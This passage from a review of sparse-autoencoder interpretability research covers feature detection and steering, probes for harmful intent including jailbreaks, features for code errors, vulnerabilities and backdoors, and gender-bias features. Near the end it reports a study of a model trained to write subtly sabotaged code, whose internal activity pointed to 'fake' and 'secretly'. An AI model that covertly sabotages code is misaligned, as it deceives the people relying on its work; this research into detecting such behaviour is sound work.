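Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They had 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained it. The concepts came from the features' automated labels, so each had a feature whose label matched it.

For detection, the table gives the chance that a method scores a text containing the concept higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score, also from 0 to 2, is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

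| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a classifier on the residual stream) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

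Features were much better at detection when Wu and colleagues selected them using the training examples instead of the labels. The dictionaries therefore often contained a suitable feature that selection by label had missed. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labelling, which they say tends to focus on particular tokens and miss higher-level abstractions.

However, word counts detected concepts almost as well as the best-fitting features did. Most of the concepts in these texts must have been recognizable from vocabulary alone, so the detection scores are little evidence of how well a feature can detect an idea such as secrecy, which has few words of its own. The features that were better at detecting a concept were no better at steering the model than features whose labels matched the concept, and both were much less effective than asking the model to mention it.

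Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* was unfair to features. They labelled the features of the larger Gemma 2 model with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it tended to be active throughout posts with that tag and not elsewhere. For several of the 11 sites they used, features with these labels steered about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting. Adding a filter for features that directly affect the output made only a modest difference, so features that track a topic well also tend to steer towards it.

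Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result covers only concepts that have a good feature. Most of the tags are also topics, which limits the result further. Even so, it suggests that poor labels caused much of the weak steering in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and see its main use in research.

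The evidence against features is stronger for detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Each classifier used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the residual stream, then tested whether adding the feature-based classifiers to the ordinary ones improved results.

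On average, using features brought no meaningful gain, whether training data was plentiful, as scarce as two examples, or short of one class. When some of the training labels were wrong, a feature-based classifier did no better than an ordinary one. Anthropic's result about scarce examples concerned steering, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but features evidently have no general advantage when data is scarce.

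Feature-based classifiers often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English, on the same scale as the detection column above. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

Smith and colleagues tested a task closer to a safety application, detecting whether a user intends harm. Some of their harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its training. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but only asked, for example, how many words it contained. The final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

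An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single feature could separate the training examples well. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original residual stream, which suggests that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent.

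Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe is combining many other concepts, or that it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Either way, the features worked less well than the probe for this task. Because of this and negative results from other groups, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as one tool among several.

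### Concepts that nobody specified

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that such comparisons are the wrong test of the method's main strength. Training a linear probe requires a concept and examples of it. An autoencoder produces its features first, and a researcher can then look through them for concepts nobody had in mind, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model's answers.

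Templeton and colleagues also expected this to be the main benefit. They give an example of what can go wrong without it, from a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that represented a black or a white piece on each square, but the network represented each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. A probe for colour therefore starts from the wrong concept, a problem an autoencoder avoids because researchers don't have to choose a concept before training it.

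That doesn't guarantee it will find the right one. Templeton and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello network.

Two cases suggest that features can help researchers discover flaws in datasets. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed from the active features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this, which probably helped the linear probes too, since a probe could have learned the same accidental pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature separated the two quite well but responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

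Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature for ungrammatical text on a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it led them to suspect that many of the labels were wrong. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the panel considerably more often than an ordinary classifier did.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary classifiers could also have revealed both flaws. The features were not strictly necessary, but they came with labels, or tools for producing them, that made the flaws easy to notice. An ordinary classifier also combines everything useful for the task into one direction, which a dictionary splits into parts that a person can examine separately.

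A search also can't find a concept that the dictionary is missing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. Sonnet's dictionaries explain at least 65%. Real models may be easier or harder than the synthetic data, but researchers can't tell from explained variance how many concepts a dictionary is missing.

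## The feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues looked for complex features in programming text because code allows precise statements about what is correct. A Python program that uses an undefined variable will stop with an error, whereas people can disagree about whether an essay contains a mistake. They started with a short Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable misspelled as "rihgt". The code error feature (1M/1013764) was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

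### Ruling out other labels

One example fits many labels. The feature might have responded to mistakes in Python, misspellings, errors in any program, or just the letters "rihgt".

The feature was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. Scheme looks very little like Python (it writes a + b as (+ a b)). The feature was inactive on typos in English prose, so it isn't a general typo detector.

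The feature also responds to code errors that aren't typos. To check this, the team tested it on an expression that divides by zero and a function call with invalid input, and it was active on both. Division by zero follows the rules of the language and fails only when the program runs.

The texts that most activate the feature in the autoencoder's training data are just as varied. They include an attempt to import a module called "notAValidPythonModule", a write to memory address zero, a loop that repeats until 0 equals 1, and a script ending in "exit 1", which conventionally signals that a program has failed. That script may contain no mistake, since a correct program should signal failure when something goes wrong. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but "errors" here has to include failures that don't result from a mistake.

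Much of this code also looks deliberately written to fail, perhaps to demonstrate or test an error. Six of the eight examples the team displays contain a word or name that hints at the failure, such as "wrong", "unsafe" or "thisFunctionCrashes". The feature can be active without such a hint, as it is on "rihgt". But a feature that meant "an error message is coming" would be active on nearly all the same inputs, and the tests so far don't rule out that interpretation.

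Another useful test would be a program that spells the variable "rihgt" everywhere. The program would look just as odd but run correctly, so a feature for errors should be inactive on it.

The team did not establish that feature 1M/1013764 covers every kind of error in code, and suspects that Sonnet has many features for different kinds. A handful of examples is also too few to estimate how often the feature misses a real bug, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to detect bugs.

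### What steering did

To find out whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes, the team clamped it in three experiments.

| Prompt | Clamped value | What Sonnet wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Large and positive | An invented error message |
| Code with a bug | Large and negative | The output the code would have given without the bug |
| Code with a bug, then ">>>" | Large and negative | The code again, without the bug |

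The invented error message included a real person's name, which Anthropic removed before publication. Real error messages often list file paths containing a user's name, which may be where the name came from.

The experiment on buggy code is more informative. Sonnet can write the output of a working version only if it represents what the code was supposed to do. Clamping changes the residual stream along only one direction, so this information must come from elsewhere in the model's activity. Sonnet therefore seems to represent the purpose of the code separately from the presence of an error.

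Python displays ">>>" when it is waiting for a new line of code. In the last experiment, this made code a more natural continuation than output, and Sonnet wrote the function correctly. Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, but they think the fact that it occurs at all points to a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

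The least reliable of the three results is also the one that most favours the label "errors in code" over "an error message is coming". The second label would explain the other two experiments, where raising the feature produced an error message and lowering it produced normal output. It is harder to see why lowering such a feature would make Sonnet repair the code. The two labels are similar, though, since a model can't predict an error message for "rihgt" without somehow detecting that the name is wrong.

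The results with negative values also call for some caution, since no real text produces them. Clamping the feature to zero on buggy code would be a better test of whether Sonnet relies on it in ordinary use.

However, a direction can distinguish buggy from correct code and still not work, as the team found with the directions it built from a few examples.

### Errors, vulnerabilities and backdoors

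Two other Sonnet features are easy to confuse with this one. The unsafe code feature (1M/570621) responds to security vulnerabilities, and the backdoor feature (34M/1385669) responds to backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. A login page shows how the three concepts differ:

- **Error:** the page crashes if the password field is empty.
- **Vulnerability:** the page works for ordinary users, but someone who types database commands into the name field can read everyone's data.
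- **Backdoor:** the page also accepts a secret password that its programmer added on purpose.

A backdoor does what its author intended, so a program can have one without containing any errors. Errors overlap more with vulnerabilities, because many vulnerabilities are mistakes that an attacker can exploit. One of the code error feature's top examples, the write to memory address zero, has the tag "unsafe".

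The unsafe code feature is also active on images of people bypassing security. These images contain no code, so "unsafe code" is probably too narrow a label, and "getting around a protection" may be closer. All the evidence for the code error feature comes from programming text, and the feature is not active on English typos, which suggests that "in code" belongs in its label.

The features also have different effects when steered. When the team clamped the unsafe code or backdoor feature to a high value, Sonnet wrote code with the corresponding flaw. Clamping the code error feature to a high value made Sonnet treat working code as though it had failed. A feature for errors therefore does not necessarily cause the model to make them.

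### Features for correctness in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude 3 Sonnet's activity, so they have looked for similar features in open models. Most have tested whether a feature can separate programs that work from programs that don't, which is harder than detecting a typo like "rihgt".

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2-2b on 1,000 basic Python problems. Each prompt described the problem and included three test cases, and the model's solution counted as correct if it passed all three. They chose two features from more than 400,000 across the model's 26 layers, one whose activation was most reliably higher when the solution was wrong and one whose activation was most reliably higher when it was right.

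The features were measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the feature for wrong solutions can't have been responding to a bug. At most, it responded to something about the problem that made failure likely, which could be quite superficial. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also predicts success from the prompt, and reports that prompt length alone predicts it better than guessing.

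Tahimic and Cheng describe their feature as a reliable predictor of errors. It flagged 98.5% of the problems that the model got wrong, and 70.3% of the problems it flagged were ones the model got wrong. The usual way to combine two such figures is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × 0.703 × 0.985 / (0.703 + 0.985) ≈ 0.82

But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems. Flagging every answer as a failure would catch all the failures and be right 70.1% of the time, which also gives an F1 of 0.82. On a measure that can't be raised by flagging everything, where guessing scores 0.5, the feature scored only about 0.6.

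*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for actual bugs. The team collected pairs of Java functions, one with a bug and one with the bug fixed, from three sources: 488 bugs from established open-source projects, 90 recent bugs from GitHub, and 162 bugs that researchers had inserted into programming exercises. They passed the functions through GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2B and selected the features that differed most within the pairs. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then used these features to label each function as buggy or fixed. The best of these classifiers did better than three other models that the team had trained for the task.

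The table compares the best F1 scores from both studies with the score for giving the same answer every time.

| Test | Features | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Tahimic and Cheng: wrong solutions | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Tahimic and Cheng: correct solutions | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Melo and colleagues: recent GitHub bugs | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Melo and colleagues: established projects | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Melo and colleagues: inserted bugs | 0.67 | 0.67 |

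In the table, the feature for correct solutions beats its baseline slightly, while the feature for wrong solutions doesn't beat its baseline. This doesn't support Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that Gemma represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. Later work, including *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), has repeated their conclusion.

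The 0.89 is much better than its baseline, but the test set was a fifth of 90 pairs, or about 36 functions. Surprisingly, the best result on the established projects came from GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019 that can barely program. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, since other researchers have found features that look interpretable even in models with random weights. One of Melo and colleagues' examples is a GPT-2 feature that is active where a function builds a web address by joining pieces of text. The buggy version of the function puts a slash in the wrong place, but the fixed version also joins the same pieces.

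Tahimic and Cheng also tried to improve Gemma's code by steering with a feature that was active more often before correct solutions than before wrong ones. Adding its direction fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At Gemma's success rate, this would fix about 28 solutions and break about 44 per 1,000 problems.

They then altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction. 83.6% of the previously correct solutions then failed, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. They took this as proof that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. But the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing, and the tokens that the direction most promotes are spaces, tabs and comment marks. The direction may therefore be necessary for writing any code, not only correct code.

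### Hard problems and planted bugs

A signal that predicts failure well may be responding to difficult problems instead of faulty programs. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares six ways of predicting whether a program is correct without running it. None used a sparse autoencoder, and most measured the activity of two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, as they judged a finished program. Predictors trained on one set of problems worked fairly well on another, but largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited success ranking programs written for the same problem, where a real response to bugs would be most useful.

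The obvious remedy is to compare programs that differ only in the bug. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried this on four open models in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They planted bugs in correct programs with small edits, such as changing a plus to a minus, and computed a direction from the resulting pairs. On one of their two benchmarks, the direction separated the planted bugs from the correct code with high accuracy. But when it had to pick the correct program from several that a model had written, it did no better than an earlier version of the method, which used models' own failed attempts and had picked the correct program out of four in 41% to 63% of cases.

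This is a reason for caution about the code error feature, because "rihgt" and division by zero are also planted bugs, and they are easy to see without knowing what the program is for. Models' own mistakes are often harder to spot. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but the model's program looked at the odd positions. You can't find that error without knowing the task. The published tests of Sonnet's feature don't include an error of this kind.

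A model may not need a feature for faults to find them. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b classifies 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. They report that some of the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention, respond to safe coding patterns, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when these heads do not respond. Replacing layer 11's output with its average cut detection from 100% to 6%, but this ablation is fairly blunt evidence for their explanation, since a whole layer does many things.

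If a model does represent faults directly, the signal may be too faint for an ordinary autoencoder to learn. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured the average difference between vulnerable and safe code and found that in the deeper layers it was less than 5% as large as the activity the two had in common. An autoencoder that ignores such a small difference loses little accuracy in reconstruction. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the features for predicting whether code is vulnerable:

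L = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty + γ × classification error

Here γ (gamma) sets how much the labels matter. The change improved detection by up to 318% on unfamiliar code, measured by a correlation score on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can only grow that much if it starts below 0.24, so the task was very hard for the baseline method. Sonnet's autoencoder was trained without error labels, so finding a feature for errors was evidence that Sonnet already had one. A feature trained to predict vulnerabilities is weaker evidence of what the model had already learned.

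*CodeCircuit* (2026) infers whether code is correct from a graph of many features, rather than from a single feature. The graph shows how the features affect one another and the model's output. A graph may suit errors better than a single feature if correctness depends on how several parts of a program fit together. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes.

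### Bugs that nobody has pointed out

In *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, its internal activity contains the word "ERROR".

Anthropic did not use a sparse autoencoder for this. It used a new method called the Jacobian lens, which the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes in detail. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later on. It scores every token with

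scores = **W** norm(**J** **x**)

where **x** is the residual stream at some layer. **J** is a table of D × D numbers that estimates how a small change in **x** would affect the residual stream at the final layer, at the same token and later ones. "Norm" rescales the result, and **W** is the model's own table for converting its final residual stream into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the model is most ready to use.

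Like attribution, the lens relies on gradients, but **J** is an average over 1,000 prompts, whereas attribution uses the gradient on one. The averaging is meant to pick out what a pattern of activity generally leads the model to talk about, whatever the current text is. The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, such as "ERROR", which rules out "division by zero". The paper says the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately.

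Anthropic also applied the lens to a model it had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model began answering ordinary coding requests, the highest-scoring words included "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately", even when the code looked unremarkable. These words describe an intentional flaw, such as a backdoor, better than they describe a mistake.

The July finding makes it more plausible that Claude models represent errors in code before anyone mentions them, since a different method found signs of this in a later model. But it doesn't test the 2024 feature, 1M/1013764, which belongs to a dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It also doesn't settle what that feature means, because a model predicting an error message would also be ready to write "ERROR". A direct test would apply the lens to Claude 3 Sonnet and measure the cosine similarity between the direction for "error" and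 the feature's direction.

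## The feature for gender bias in professions

The gender bias feature (34M/24442848) activates on text about how many women or men do a particular job. In the examples Templeton and colleagues show, one writer puts the ratio of female to male nurses in the US at about 10 to 1, and another observes that most school teachers are women while most professors are men. Another passage is about women who worked as programmers, and in another the writer says they might use "she" for a dental hygienist because over 90% of hygienists are women.

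None of these passages contains the word "bias" or calls the imbalance unfair. The closest is a remark that seems to connect a job's low pay with its having "traditionally been a women's job". Yet Templeton and colleagues label the feature "Gender bias awareness", and Anthropic announced it as a feature for "discussions of gender bias in professions". The paper also describes the texts as about "professional gender disparities", which fits them better because a disparity is a difference in numbers and doesn't imply a fault in how someone judges or treats people, as "bias" does.

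### The nurse sentence

Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". With the feature clamped on, Sonnet used female pronouns and discussed how women have historically dominated nursing. Durmus and colleagues (2024) give the full answers at three strengths in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*.

| Steering factor | What Sonnet wrote |
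|---|---|
| 0 | Six possible endings, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he" |
| 5 | One ending with "she", then a comment that nursing is historically female-dominated but that there are also many male nurses |
| 12 | No ending, only a rambling comment about the lack of men in elementary teaching |

The pronouns are weak evidence of an effect, because Sonnet used female pronouns in five of its six endings without any steering. The clearer change is that Sonnet began to comment on the job's gender balance. At a factor of 12 it switched to a different job, so the feature's direction probably has little to do with nurses in particular. These are single answers, though, and another run might have produced something different.

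### Three concepts that fit

At least three concepts could explain these results:

- **Awareness of bias:** the recognition that people unfairly tie a job to one gender.
- **A statistical fact:** the share of women or men in a job.
- **The stereotyped association:** the link that makes "she" more likely after "nurse", whether or not anyone remarks on it.

The best evidence for awareness is the answer at a factor of 5, in which Sonnet defended "she" as a common convention and then pointed out that many nurses are men. The writer of the dental hygienist passage also explains a choice of pronoun, which takes some awareness of the issue.

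Most of the texts that activate the feature state a statistical fact, such as a ratio, a percentage or a majority. They include one about a job done mostly by men, and a passage about women as programmers that goes against the usual stereotype.

These texts give less support to the idea that the feature represents the association itself. If it represented only the link between nurses and women, you would expect its strongest examples to include ordinary sentences about a nurse and her patients. Such sentences might still activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues note that weak activations of their more hateful bias features can correspond to subtler discrimination.

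A few invented sentences would separate the three. The table shows where the feature should be active under each interpretation.

| Sentence | Awareness | Fact | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse picked up her bag." | No | No | Yes |
| "Nine in ten nurses here are women." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Most welders at this firm are women." | No | Yes | No |
| "Patients take her for a nurse, but she's the surgeon." | Yes | No | Yes |

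In all three cases, the feature should stay inactive on a control such as "Nine in ten nurses here work nights." If it activated, it would be responding to statistics about jobs in general.

A steering experiment could use jobs for which the facts and the stereotypes differ. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (*More Women, Same Stereotypes*, 2025) had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. They inferred each main character's gender from the name and ranked the occupations by their share of men. They compared this ranking with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.62 with the labour statistics and 0.72 with the ratings. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings, although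 the models also wrote far more female characters than expected from either source.

The ratings date from 2003 and the labour statistics from 2023, so the models may partly reflect an older workforce. But related evidence suggests that models exaggerate gender imbalances in jobs. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kotek and colleagues, in which models' pronoun choices were more stereotyped than the US labour force.

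Researchers could repeat the story experiment on Sonnet with the gender bias feature clamped. The ranking should move towards the labour statistics if the feature represents facts about jobs, and towards the ratings if it represents the stereotype. If it represents awareness of bias, the jobs should become more alike. Neither of Anthropic's two studies of the feature includes such a test.

It would also be useful to test whether Sonnet still prefers "she" after "nurse" when the feature is set to zero. If it does, the association must come from elsewhere in the model. This seems likely, since models make such associations even when nobody is discussing gender bias. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models guessed a person's gender after reading a sentence about them. When something associated with women appeared in the scene, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across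 all the concepts tested, mentioning a concept in the scene had 73% as large an effect as linking it directly to the person. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for first names. Four models were better at identifying a person's job when the gender suggested by the name matched the stereotype for that job.

### Related features

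Templeton and colleagues list several other features about gender. Claude wrote most of the labels.

| Feature | Label, shortened |
|---|---|
| 34M/3104705 | Whether women should hold power in government or leadership |
| 34M/1614120 | Gender roles, especially attitudes to working mothers |
| 34M/13259199 | Gender stereotypes about behaviours, traits and roles |
| 34M/29046097 | Women's capabilities, intelligence and achievements |

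The features for leadership and gender roles concern what women should do, and the one for stereotypes concerns what people believe women and men are like. By contrast, the examples for the gender bias feature mostly describe who does a job. The separate feature for stereotypes is some evidence that the gender bias feature doesn't represent the stereotype itself, but not strong evidence, because a dictionary can divide one idea among several features.

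The labels also don't indicate which side a text takes. Essays arguing for and against women governing would both fit the leadership label. The stereotype feature also has more than one label. Durmus and colleagues call it "Gender stereotypes, sexist beliefs", which sounds more like holding the stereotypes than discussing them.

### Effects on tests of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering with any of 29 features made Claude 3 Sonnet more or less biased. The 29 included the gender bias feature and the ones for gender roles and stereotypes. The team measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias. In many questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. In an invented example, a man and a woman are at a hospital, and the question is which one is the nurse. The right answer is that you can't tell, and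 a model that keeps choosing the woman gets a higher bias score.

The team also had to check that steering didn't break the model. It used MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and tried steering factors from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on both tests changed little, and beyond that range it fell sharply. The range was about the same for all 29 features. The nurse answer that lost track of the question used a factor of 12, well outside this range.

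Turning up the gender bias feature from a factor of −5 to 5 raised Sonnet's gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age bias. Anthropic calls the rise in age bias an off-target effect.

The result counts against the idea that the feature represents awareness of bias, because a model that is more alert to bias should be less likely to assume that the woman is the nurse. A reminder that most nurses are women would give the model a reason to guess that she is. The rise is consistent with the feature representing either the statistical fact or the association. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender in its answers, which would be scored as bias. It also warns that its labels identify a feature's topic but not necessarily its direction. None of this explains the rise in age bias.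 Perhaps the feature makes the model rely more on generalisations about groups of any kind, but the study didn't test that.

Features for impartiality worked much better. At a factor of 5, one labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no clear loss of accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality also tended to lower bias in all nine categories, but it slightly reduced accuracy. Someone who wanted a less biased model and chose a feature by its label might well have amplified "Gender bias awareness", which would have made the model more biased.

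The study also used questions about political opinions, where the off-target effects were sometimes larger than the intended ones. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6% over the range, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Prompts also had off-target effects. Sonnet gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt described a position moderately in favour of abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when it described one moderately against. The model may have learned from its training text that these opinions go together, in which case any method of changing one is likely to change the other.

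Anthropic estimated the answers from only ten samples per question, so small differences could be noise. It also steered the model during both the question and the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Researchers can also remove the features that carry information about gender, instead of amplifying a feature about bias. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers deliberately trained the classifier on misleading data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by learning either profession or gender.

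They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that used only gender would be right about the profession half the time. The original classifier got only 61.9% of professions right, and its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

To correct this, the team used attribution to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of these, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The team set all 55 to zero.

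| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The "worst group" is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy on profession. Retraining on the same misleading biographies worked nearly as well as training on balanced data. The comparison with neurons gave the neurons an advantage, because the team chose them using the balanced data, which the person judging the features never saw. Hardly any of the neurons made sense to a person, so choosing them by hand wasn't practical.

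This is strong evidence that the features carried information about gender and that a person could recognise them. It is weaker evidence of stereotypes inside the language model, because Pythia supplied the information about gender, but the classifier learned the link between gender and profession from the biographies. The 55 features therefore differ in kind from Sonnet's gender bias feature, whose examples are explicit remarks about women and men at work.

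The result also depends more on retraining in larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two Gemma 2 models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Removing features raised accuracy on profession only from 69.6% to 72.8% for the 2B model and from 70.8% to 77.1% for the 9B model. After retraining, accuracy was 94.2% and 96.0%. Removal did reduce how often the classifiers' answers matched the person's gender to only slightly above chance, but without retraining the classifiers still made poor use of the remaining information.

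Yin and colleagues also tried an older method that doesn't use an autoencoder. It gives the classifier only scores for how closely the model's activity matches each concept on a chosen list. This method reached 90.1% and 94.7%, so features did modestly better, and only after retraining.

### Reducing bias in the language model itself

Removing a stereotype that the language model has learned for itself is harder. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a gender to each of 41 professions, and separately to first names. They wanted to reduce the stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising that a name usually belongs to a man or a woman. They measured bias by how far the model's answers were from an even split:

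KL = Σ P(c) log₂ (P(c) / R(c))

Here P(c) is the share of answers that give gender c, and R(c) is 0.5, the share in an even split. The sum is over the two genders. If the model calls a nurse a woman half the time, the result is 0. If it does so nine times in ten, the result is about 0.53, and if it always does, the result is 1. This measure can't distinguish a stereotype from an accurate belief about the workforce, because it counts both as bias.

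The best method for reducing gender bias was to ablate the features with the highest attribution when the model assigned genders to names. This reduced bias about professions by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy on names. The bias didn't change for most professions, and the reduction came from a few, such as cook, CEO and supervisor.

Shan and Mueller report that the 100 features with the highest attribution for the model's answers responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to explicit mentions of a demographic group, so a search for gender would not find them. They think the model uses formal style as a proxy for stereotypes about competence. They base this interpretation on reading examples, but it would help explain why a model can have a stereotype without relying on a feature labelled as one.

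The same approach had mixed results on other biases. Removing features chosen by attribution on the names task cut racial bias about professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. But removing features chosen by attribution on the task of predicting how much education a job requires increased bias about education by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Removing features chosen by their correlation with education levels instead reduced this bias by about 31%.

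Average bias can also fall while bias about individual professions grows. Suppose a model favours the stereotypical answer by 30 percentage points for both nurses and engineers. If steering changes these gaps to +50 and −50, the average gap falls from 30 to 0, but the model is more biased about each job. *DSO* (2025) found that existing steering methods often have this problem.

Features that aren't about bias can also improve a model's score on a bias test. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) automatically chose features whose activation correlated well with correct answers, then used them to steer Gemma-2 2B. On BBQ questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, features chosen on those questions raised accuracy from 59.1% to 62.1%, while features chosen on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, raised it to 64.0%. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from answering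 multiple-choice questions better, and may have little to do with stereotypes.

Reducing bias doesn't require an autoencoder. A direction built from a few examples had already steered Sonnet about as well as its gender bias feature. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025) describes a way to find a gender direction without labelled examples and use it to reduce bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of BBQ, a bias test, to compute eight directions, one for each kind of bias. These improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ and 8.3% on a second test, CLEAR-Bias, but by only 1% on a third, StereoSet. The directions did better than prompting on all three tests, though the small gain on StereoSet suggests that they are partly specific to BBQ.

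A model that does well on such tests may still have the associations. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for them in three open models by building a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. They then added details such as "I'm a woman" to questions about work and measured how far the model's activity extended in that direction. These details sometimes changed the internal score even when the difficulty of the model's answer stayed about the same. The paper describes gender differences within particular professions, but a note on its averaged results reports no significant differences by gender or race.

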